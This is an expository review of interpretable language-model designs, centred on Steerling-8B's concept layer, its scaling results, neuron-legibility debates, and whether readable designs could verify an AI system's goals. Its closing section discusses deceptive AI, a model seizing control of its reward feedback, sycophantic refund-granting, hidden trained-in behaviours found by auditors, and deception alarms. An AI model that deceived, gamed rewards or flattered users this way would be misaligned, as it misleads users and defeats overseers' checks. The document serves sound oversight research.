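Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learn several "sense vectors" for every word in the vocabulary. A transformer sets only the weight of each sense in a given context, and the prediction comes from the weighted sum. A reader can look up which words a sense vector makes more likely, but the senses have no names. Concept bottleneck language models use named concepts. Chung-En Sun and colleagues, for example, used ChatGPT to define concepts for sorting news into categories such as sport and business. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam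 Ismail and colleagues extended bottlenecks from classifying to generating, and added unnamed variables for whatever the named concepts miss. These bottlenecks had few concepts.

The strongest claim that such designs can be scaled up comes from Guide Labs, a company where Ismail is now a researcher. Its release post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), announced a model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to training data. Madsen and colleagues later described the design and its tests in the paper that set out the five conditions.

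### Splitting the last hidden state

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model with about 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with a mask marker, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats this until the block is full. Masking also helps with readability, because a tester can measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a mask. This test satisfies the validity condition because masks appeared throughout the model's training.

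The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer. At each position it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual channel.

A small network gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as h. The layer multiplies each vector by its concept's activation and adds up the results. It does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have vectors but no names. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones. The residual channel is what remains of h after subtracting both sums.

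A token's logit is the sum of the products of matching entries in h and the token's list W, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. In this example with invented numbers, the hidden state has only two entries, h = (3, 1). The model is writing a match report and choosing between "goal", with W = (1.5, 1), and "save", with W = (1.7, 0.2).

| Part | Activation × vector | Adds to "goal" | Adds to "save" |
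|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | 0.8 × (2, 0.5) = (1.6, 0.4) | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Known concept "goalkeeping" | 0.5 × (0.4, −0.4) = (0.2, −0.2) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (1.6, 1) = (0.8, 0.5) | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Residual channel | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 5.50 | 5.30 |

Deleting "football" from the sum lowers the logit of "goal" by exactly 2.80, so agreement holds with a tolerance of zero. This exactness is guaranteed because the residual channel is defined as whatever is left over, so the parts add up to h no matter what the concept vectors are. If "football" had the vector (−7, 40), the residual would change to compensate and "goal" would still score 5.50. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows this construction by drawing Steerling-8B as a series of steps, the last two of which remove the concept information from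 the hidden state and then add it back. Whether the split explains anything depends on how much of the score comes from the named concepts and whether their names are right.

### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts covered the range of text that a language model trains on, so Guide Labs built one, called Atlas, in three stages.

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, and have Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, attach 10 to 15 short tags to each chunk. This gave about 14 million different tags.
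2. Group the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity, and discard about 17,000 clusters that Mistral Small scored as incoherent. Have it write a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates.
3. Train a smaller model on 2.3 million of the chunks to recognise the concepts, and use it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The library has about 33,600 concepts for what a text is about, 80 for its tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for issues related to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%.

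Mistral Small also rated the labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the chunk). The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's predicted labels on new text averaged 2.94, or "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues count any label that scores at least 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as a tangential relation. Human raters scored small samples about 0.4 higher than the judge did.

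A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so the researchers also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks. If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.5% of the words in the football chunks and 0.001% of all words, it is 500 times as common there and goes near the top of the list. Nine people saw only these lists and wrote a name for each. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%.

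Eight people then rated, from 1 to 5, how well several names fitted a word list, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the human names 3.50, while names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

This is good evidence that the Atlas names are sensible, but the comparison with people isn't quite fair. Mistral Small was given 50 to 100 tags from a cluster before naming it, whereas the people had seen only the word lists. The ratings also covered 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library. They tested whether a name fits a list of words from the corpus, but the interpretation condition concerns what the trained model's variable encodes.

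### Giving the concepts work to do

Since the three parts always add up to h, a model could leave everything in the residual channel and make no use of the concepts. Extra losses discourage this during training. The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk without marking which token expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of h that the correctly labelled known concepts leave out. An independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones represent. Training also randomly switches off part of the residual channel, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

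Information can also leak through the exact values of the activations. To limit this, the team replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, always at the start of training and half the time later on. When they phased the replacement out completely in a smaller test model, accuracy did not change, but the match between concepts and their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

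They nevertheless phased it out in the final 150 billion tokens of training, called mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model. After that, ordinary language training can reshape the activations. Because these are soft values between 0 and 1, they can carry extra information, just as values of 0.9 and 0.8 for "has fur" distinguished cats from dogs. None of the published metrics measures this leakage.

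### Scaling up

To find out whether readability becomes more expensive as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models with between 10 million and 5 billion parameters. One family consisted of ordinary models that predict text from left to right and one of diffusion models, and each had a counterpart with the concept layer. They tracked four metrics in the models with the layer:

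- Concept loss: how far the activations are from the labels on new text (lower is better).
- Independence loss: how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together (lower is better).
- Concept contribution: the share of the logit's absolute size that comes from known and unknown concepts together (higher is better).
- Known concept alignment: a rating by Mistral Small, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector favours most match its name (higher is better).

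All four measures improved with compute in both families. The researchers then fitted curves to the small models' results and used the curves to predict Steerling-8B's values. One curve depends only on compute, and the other depends on the number of parameters and training tokens.

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Measured after mid-training | Measured after instruction tuning |
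|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The predictions for contribution and alignment are close. The concept loss of 0.002 does not show that Steerling-8B recognises concepts well, because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each test chunk, so a model that gave each of the 33,732 concepts the same probability, 8 in 33,732, whatever the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

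The predictions for independence loss disagree. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the measured value was better than the prediction from compute. But it was two and a half times worse than the prediction from size and data, which fitted the small models better. The loss got sharply worse in the last third of the main training run, and the small test runs had given no sign of this. Mid-training reversed some of the increase, but instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, pushed the loss above its earlier values.

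The main claim about performance is that the concept layer adds a small, fixed penalty as models scale up. In the left-to-right models, ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.87 without the layer and 0.85 with it, so the gap narrowed slightly. This is partly because the library is the same size in every model. It makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it puts small models at a greater disadvantage.

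Madsen and colleagues describe the range of compute as three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. The planned comparison runs cover a factor of about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with the layer cover a factor of about 30. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, which extends the range well past 1,000, but it has no counterpart without the layer. The evidence for a fixed penalty therefore comes from models trained with at most about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute.

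The curves did predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the measured value was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) means that the model typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than predicted. A simpler extrapolation was off by 0.47 nats. The curves' forecast was good for one so far beyond the data. Its accuracy shows that the loss is predictable, but the layer could still make the model worse.

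### How much of the score has a name

The concept contribution of 0.876 includes unknown concepts as well as named ones, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones. Named concepts could therefore account for almost any share up to 88%. In the invented example, the concept contribution for "goal" is 4.60 out of 5.50, or 84%, but named concepts supply only 2.90, or 53% of the 5.50. Unknown concepts make up as many as 128 of the 160 concepts behind each token, and they lack the card that the paper's own definition of a concept requires.

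The metric also adds up absolute values, which can hide a large residual. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The residual then supplies half of the final logit of 2, but the concept contribution is 90%.

Even a large named share may not explain why the model chose one word over another. In the example, "football" supports "goal" and "save" equally, and the named concepts together favour "save" by 0.2. The model chooses "goal" because the unknown concept and the residual favour it by 0.4. This problem is especially likely with topic names, because a topic raises the scores of many related words at once, and topics make up most of the Atlas library.

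Removing the residual channel would raise the contribution to 1 by construction. When the team tried this on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was much higher throughout, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from about 36% to 31%. They kept the channel. The completeness dilemma remained even with more than 130,000 concepts available.

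The separation between known and unknown concepts is also weaker than full independence, because the loss only measures whether the two parts are linearly correlated. A number and its absolute value can pass such a test, as they did in the additive models, so an unknown concept could depend heavily on a known one and still look independent. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is the property they need, because the parts combine by addition. Linear independence does keep the parts from counting the same linear contribution twice, but it doesn't show that a concept's name covers all the information in its variable.

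### Accuracy against similar models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks before instruction tuning, about 11% behind the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. It beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the best of the six, OLMo 2, by almost 16 points. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, 26% behind the average of five such models. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how a readable model would do against current ones.

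Training mistakes explain some of the model's gap with Llama 3. The team hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training raised the MMLU score by 17 points, to 46.4%, compared with 65.4% for Llama 3. Without an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer, nobody can say how much of the remaining gap comes from the layer, the diffusion method, the amount of compute or these mistakes.

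### Turning a concept up or down

Named variables should also let people control the model. To steer towards a concept, the software adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several of the transformer's layers while the model generates text. Mistral Small then scores the text from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expresses the concept and its quality.

After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, for a combined score of 1.02. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, for a better combined score of 1.16. Roughly a third of less common concepts never activated, however strongly the team steered toward them. The team had not trained the model on such interventions, so the interventions violated the validity condition. During mid-training, the team added four short phases in which they injected concepts and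 rewarded the model for responding, and steering's combined score rose to 1.15. That roughly matches prompting's earlier score, but the paper gives no prompting score for the improved model.

The exact sum can't be used to predict the effect of this kind of steering. An edit to the last sum changes a logit by a known amount, but a vector added in earlier layers passes through attention and feed-forward steps that can transform it in unknown ways.

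Editing one concept can also affect others. Madsen and colleagues write that the layer avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. Researchers therefore don't have to search for the vectors, but 33,732 vectors of 4,096 numbers cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap. When the team subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The team now subtracts a concept only from the tokens that the concept makes more likely.

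### What stays unread below the layer

The activation of "football" comes from a network whose input, h, is produced by 32 ordinary transformer layers. The sum shows that "football" added 2.80 to the score, but not why that concept was active or how the model combined facts to activate it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

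To show which input words mattered, the Steerling-8B paper averages the slope of the logit over a series of steps between the mask's vector and the word's vector. Training covered only the two ends of this path, because no training input blended the mask with a word, although the paper says it covered the states along the path. None of the four metrics checks whether the scores predict the effect of masking the word. For training data, the software retrieves passages that resemble the output, and the paper doesn't claim that these passages influenced it. The search relies on vectors from another model and a learned translation between the two models, so it reflects similarity within Steerling-8B only as well as the translation does.

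A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the more basic objection that training the activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The objection is wrong about the last step, where each concept changes the logit by its exact contribution. It is fair about the 32 layers before that step, which could determine the word by other means and pass on a hidden state in which the concept layer then detects a suitable topic. The published metrics can't rule that out.

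*Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026) used Steerling-8B's concept activations in research on correcting errors. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The study describes the concept library, Atlas, as a curated medical atlas, but Atlas is a general library with only 8% of its concepts in medicine. The study also appeared before the full account of the steering method was published, so it is weak evidence about how well the design could work with concepts chosen for the task.

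## Why readability at small scale has rarely reached the largest models

Steerling-8B has named concepts and 8 billion parameters, but training it took thousands of times less computation than training the strongest models. Most other readable designs have only been built at much smaller sizes. People often say this is because readability doesn't scale, which can mean that the model is too weak, that it is too expensive to train, or that its explanation is too long to read.

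### Weak, expensive or unreadable

An additive model of text, which sums one number per word, is too weak to score "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" all correctly, however much data and computing power it gets. A weight-sparse transformer can match a small dense model, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Both designs can therefore score poorly on a fixed computing budget, but a larger budget helps only the sparse transformer.

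A model can be accurate and need little compute but still have an explanation too long for anyone to read in full, like the first of the four designs in the table.

| Design | Accuracy | Cost of training | What there is to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model of hospital readmissions | Matched boosted trees | Low | 4,456 terms |
| Concept bottleneck for ImageNet, with extracted concepts | 4 points below the original network | Low; the concept labels cost about $420 | About five main concepts per prediction |
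| Weight-sparse transformer | Level of small dense models | 100 to 1,000 times higher | 9 connections for closing a string; far more for harder tasks |
| Steerling-8B | About 11% behind similar models trained with more compute | Close to an ordinary model's in small tests | Up to 160 concepts per token, most of them unnamed |

### An argument in four premises

The case for expecting the largest models to stay unreadable runs as follows.

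1. Capable models need more features than anyone can list.
2. Training rewards parts that many features share, so keeping features apart makes a model weaker or more expensive.
3. A complete explanation grows with the model, so a network of readable parts can be unreadable as a whole.
4. Developers of the strongest models will not pay for readability.
5. So models that are readable by construction will stay small, or only a part of them will be readable.

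The conclusion doesn't depend on all four premises. If readable training required no extra resources, developers' reluctance to spend them would no longer matter, but the explanation could still be too long.

### Can anyone list the features?

Nobody could write down every concept a language model uses, and some of what it uses may have no describable meaning. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who thinks a large part of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

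Automated labelling has weakened this premise. Madsen and colleagues used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Naming concepts is also cheap. De Santis and colleagues paid about 16 cents per concept in their ImageNet model, and at that rate a million concepts would cost $160,000.

A long list can still be incomplete, though. Guide Labs' software reduced its initial tags to roughly one concept for every 400. Many of those tags were synonyms or noise, but others must have marked distinctions that are now missing from the list. Steerling-8B also relies on unknown concepts and a residual channel. So software can produce the list, but nobody has yet shown that such a list covers the concepts a strong model uses.

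The survey by Yutong Gao and colleagues describes another approach, a 2024 design called codebook features. The network learns its own list of vectors, called a codebook, and rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each vector means, so training needs no labels. They have tried the design only on fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

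### Does training reward tangled parts?

Ordinary training only minimizes loss, so it should favour superposition whenever the benefit of saving neurons outweighs the interference. A designer who prevents features from sharing neurons has to add neurons or accept a higher loss. The same survey identifies a drawback of this kind for each of the five design principles it covers. For models that tie their variables to human concepts, it calls the drawback an "alignment tax".

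The best evidence that readable designs can scale is Madsen and colleagues' finding that models with a concept layer performed slightly worse than models without one, by a roughly constant margin as compute grew. They also project that the layer's share of the parameters, 4% in Steerling-8B, would fall below 1% at frontier scale.

But they compared otherwise identical models only up to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest published estimate for a frontier model, 5 × 10²⁶, is about 1.6 million times higher, so nobody knows whether the distance stays constant at that scale. The projection also assumes that the list of concepts doesn't grow. If a model 100 times larger needed a list 100 times longer, the layer's share would not fall.

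The layer's penalty may also be small because the layer constrains little of the network. It follows 32 ordinary transformer layers, in which concepts can still share neurons without restriction. Weight-sparse training constrains every layer, and its penalty is a factor of 100 or more. The penalty for readability therefore seems to depend on how much of the computation the designers try to make readable, and the constant gap that Madsen and colleagues measured is the penalty for making only the last step readable.

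### How long a complete explanation would be

The best figures on length come from ordinary models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a new research group called inneratom-ai, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For every token, the group kept the neurons that responded most strongly, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest share it could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models.

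| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

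The share of a model's neurons needed to explain a single token falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises. At one second per neuron, reading them would take about 4 hours for the smallest model and 79 hours for the largest.

This was the group's first post on the forum LessWrong, and other researchers had not yet checked the results. The 2.9% limit is also stricter for better models, since it allows a rise of 0.087 if the loss is 3 but only 0.058 if the loss is 2. This may account for some of the extra neurons. Setting neurons to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the test doesn't meet the validity condition.

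Few readers want the whole explanation, though, just as a patient needs only her own path through a decision tree. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read only selected neurons in ordinary open models, choosing them by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training.

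Reading selected parts of a model works when the reader knows what to look for, but it gives much less assurance that nothing in the unread parts matters. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this problem in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He jokingly suggested that a neuron for pointed objects might look harmless but be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of possible combinations is a real problem, since the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token form about 41 billion pairs, and a combination can involve more than two neurons.

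### What a readable frontier model would cost

Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 6,600 times as many. The strongest models of 2026 may well have used more.

A weight-sparse model would need between 5 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10²⁹ operations of training to be as capable as a dense model trained with 5 × 10²⁶. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors running at full speed without a break, which is optimistic, the dense model would take 59 days to train and the sparse one between 16 and 160 years. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who developed the method, write that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

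If the penalty stays the same as models grow, a developer who spent 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a sparse model would get roughly the ability of a dense model trained with 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 7 to 66 times Steerling-8B's compute. Such a model could be useful for research, but it is doubtful that it would still be readable at that size, given the OpenAI team's trouble with much smaller ones.

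A concept layer would add much less computation than weight sparsity. If it made up 1% of a frontier model's parameters and added about 1% to the training computation, it would require 5 × 10²⁴ extra operations. That is 66 times the computation of Steerling-8B's whole training run, but a developer could absorb it. The premise that developers will not accept the extra computation is therefore convincing for weight sparsity but much less so for concept layers.

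A developer would worry more about lost quality, since a model that falls slightly behind its rivals may lose customers. The size of that loss is still unknown because no version of Steerling-8B without the layer exists for comparison. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the layer and one without, with 10²⁴ operations each would take 0.4% of a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and extend the comparison to more than 3,000 times as much training compute.

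### Whether any frontier model is already readable by construction

The developers' own publications from 2026 give no sign that they build their strongest models to be readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November post on Anthropic's alignment blog, lists what most interpretability tools rely on: learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders, directions in the hidden state, and separate models that describe activations in words. Researchers apply all of these to models that are already trained. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide loosely based on a list that follows the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, starts with linear probes, which are also applied to trained models.

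The evidence that the largest models rarely use readable components is an absence of public reports that they do. Companies reveal little about the architecture of their closed models, so a developer could be using such a component without saying so.

Whether readable designs have reached the largest models also depends on the definition of "readable". The survey by Yutong Gao and colleagues counts mixture-of-experts models as readable designs, and by that standard any frontier model with experts would qualify. Measurements by inneratom-ai give a reason to be wary of that standard. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when the group measured them only on the tokens that the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting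 the tokens.

### Perhaps ordinary models are readable already

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues against the assumption behind all of this work, that ordinary dense networks are hard to read. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in 2020 he co-wrote one of the papers that persuaded researchers that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

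Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata says the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. He blames much of the remaining mess in InceptionV1 on its architecture. He found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. When he trained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary later improvements, he could interpret 99% to 100% of them. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, rather than mixing unrelated things.

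For language models, he counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a "pole". In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, ordinary training doesn't favor neurons with arbitrary mixtures of jobs, and weight-sparse training uses a hundred times the compute to get a separation that ordinary training already largely provides.

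Cammarata also disputes that a larger network is harder to understand. He argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons can mean, much as filled-in words in a crossword limit the remaining ones. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes him saying that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding a chosen part. He calls his most hopeful conclusion, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

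### The evidence for legible neurons

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways.

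- A second model used the description to decide whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Switching off the neuron does some damage to the model's predictions, and putting the guessed values in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This covers only strong activations.
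- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because a random passage rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would pass. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% is better evidence because the guesses were used in place of the neuron inside the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

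Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it raises the score of "John". Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result supports Cammarata and comes from researchers outside Goodfire.

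The 90% figure is weaker support than it appears, because it depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", and he counts these as offshoots of a single meaning. A stricter judge could count two or three, and a card that said only "iy" would mislead a reader about "do it yourself". IBTimes UK reports that Nanda told his readers the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata writes that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

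Enthusiasts compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023. But the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and *I Can See Everything* points out that the comparison is not like for like. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with modern tools, which provides the nearest thing to a fair comparison. According to Hindustan Times, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. That is a very large improvement on 1.7%, though he changed the standard of judgment along with the tools.

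Researchers have been similarly optimistic before. Astral Codex Ten recalls that in 2023 they found a combination of neurons that represented "God" in a model with only 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on such simplified models were failing on real ones. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and features that had seemed precise, such as "God", turned out to respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text. Cammarata's neurons avoid some of these problems because they come from large models and need no second network to extract them. But they could still prove similarly vague once people examine their weak activations closely.

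Even if his account of single neurons holds, the length problem remains. The sparsity result looks less favourable when the count includes the shared expert, a part of the model that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. By inneratom-ai's count, their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%. A neuron is part of the computation, so nativeness holds, but a reader who can name each of 286,000 neurons still doesn't know how they combine to produce a word. Readable designs could still help shorten the explanation, as Steerling-8B's concept layer does, though only for the last step.

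## What a readable design would have to show to verify an AI system's goals

The designs described so far explain single outputs, such as a price, a diagnosis or the next word. Some researchers hope people will also be able to see what an AI system is trying to achieve, so that they could refuse to use one with dangerous aims even if it behaved well during testing. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that looking inside models might also let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), which they now find only by trying them.

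Neel Nanda summarises the reasoning, then disputes it, in his May 2025 post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. A sophisticated deceptive system can give its testers whatever answers they want, but faking the computation behind the answers seems much harder. The same argument can be applied to networks that are readable by construction.

1. Developers can build such a system with enough capability to be useful.
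2. Its readable parts include whatever fixes its aims.
3. Nothing that matters to its behaviour runs through the unread parts.
4. The reading stays correct after further training and in new situations.
5. People, or tools they have good reason to trust, can do the reading before the system causes harm.
6. So people can verify the system's aims by reading it.

All five premises have to hold together. A system might display its aims perfectly and still have an unread part that overrides them.

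The capability premise has had limited support so far, since the largest readable language model exposes only its last step. *Provably safe systems* (2023) is more optimistic. It proposes replacing powerful neural networks with ordinary software that does the same job and is proven correct. It argues that this would not reduce performance, because a network loses its computational advantage once a good algorithm is known. But it also says that turning all of a system's own knowledge into code may take at least human-level general intelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the process they use to recognise their mother. A system restricted to what it can write as verified code would lose abilities of the second kind.

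### What "goal" could mean

Before anyone can verify a goal, they have to decide what would count as one. People use the word in at least three ways.

- A represented target is a variable inside the system that stands for an outcome and steers the system's actions towards it, like the setting of a thermostat.
- A disposition is an outcome that the system tends to bring about in many situations, whether or not anything inside it stands for that outcome.
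- A training objective is the quantity that training optimised, such as users' ratings.

To establish a represented target, researchers must find the variable that encodes it and show that changing that variable redirects the system's actions. For example, turning a thermostat from 70 to 75 degrees makes it heat a 72-degree room that it would otherwise have left alone. To establish a disposition, they must observe or compute the system's behaviour in many situations, including some where two candidate goals call for different actions. To establish a training objective, they need only the code and the data.

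The training objective is the easiest of these to know, but it is weak evidence of the finished system's goals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system may fail to internalise even a correctly specified goal. For instance, a system rewarded through human feedback could maximise its reward by taking control of the feedback.

Suppose developers train a customer-service model on customers' ratings, and it learns to agree to every refund because refunds please people. High ratings are the training objective, and giving refunds is the disposition, but the model may have no variable that represents either. The habit could come from thousands of small effects on phrases such as "of course", each too weak to look like an aim. An inspector who searched only for a variable representing a goal would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model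 had no goal worth worrying about.

### Having a concept in mind and wanting something

Readable language models display concepts, but a goal is more than a concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. "War" is a concept, while "a war has begun" is a proposition, which can be true or false. An attitude is a system's relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability (a credence). If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that aims to start a war.

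Some philosophers deny that AI systems can believe or want anything, since they may not have minds. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a notion broader than belief or desire, which doesn't require a mind and applies even to thermostats. A thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70.

David Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought log", a second system that takes in an AI system's computational state and lists its attitudes, such as goals and judgements, over time. In his small example, a chess player's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanism behind it.

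No log of a system's attitudes could be complete. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so someone has to decide which attitudes to record. Some attitudes are also inactive most of the time. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would store such standing attitudes in its weights and its current ones in its activations. A log of activations during testing would therefore miss a goal that becomes active only in circumstances the tests didn't cover.

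An alarm for an AI system's own deception needs to distinguish the system's concept of deception from its intent to deceive. An email assistant might have a readable variable correctly named "deception". If the assistant processed a million messages, 10,000 of them scams, the variable might be active on 9,500 of the scams because the assistant recognised them. It might also be active in all ten other cases where the assistant misled its own user. The alarm would then go off 9,510 times, and only about one alarm in a thousand would concern the assistant's own deception.

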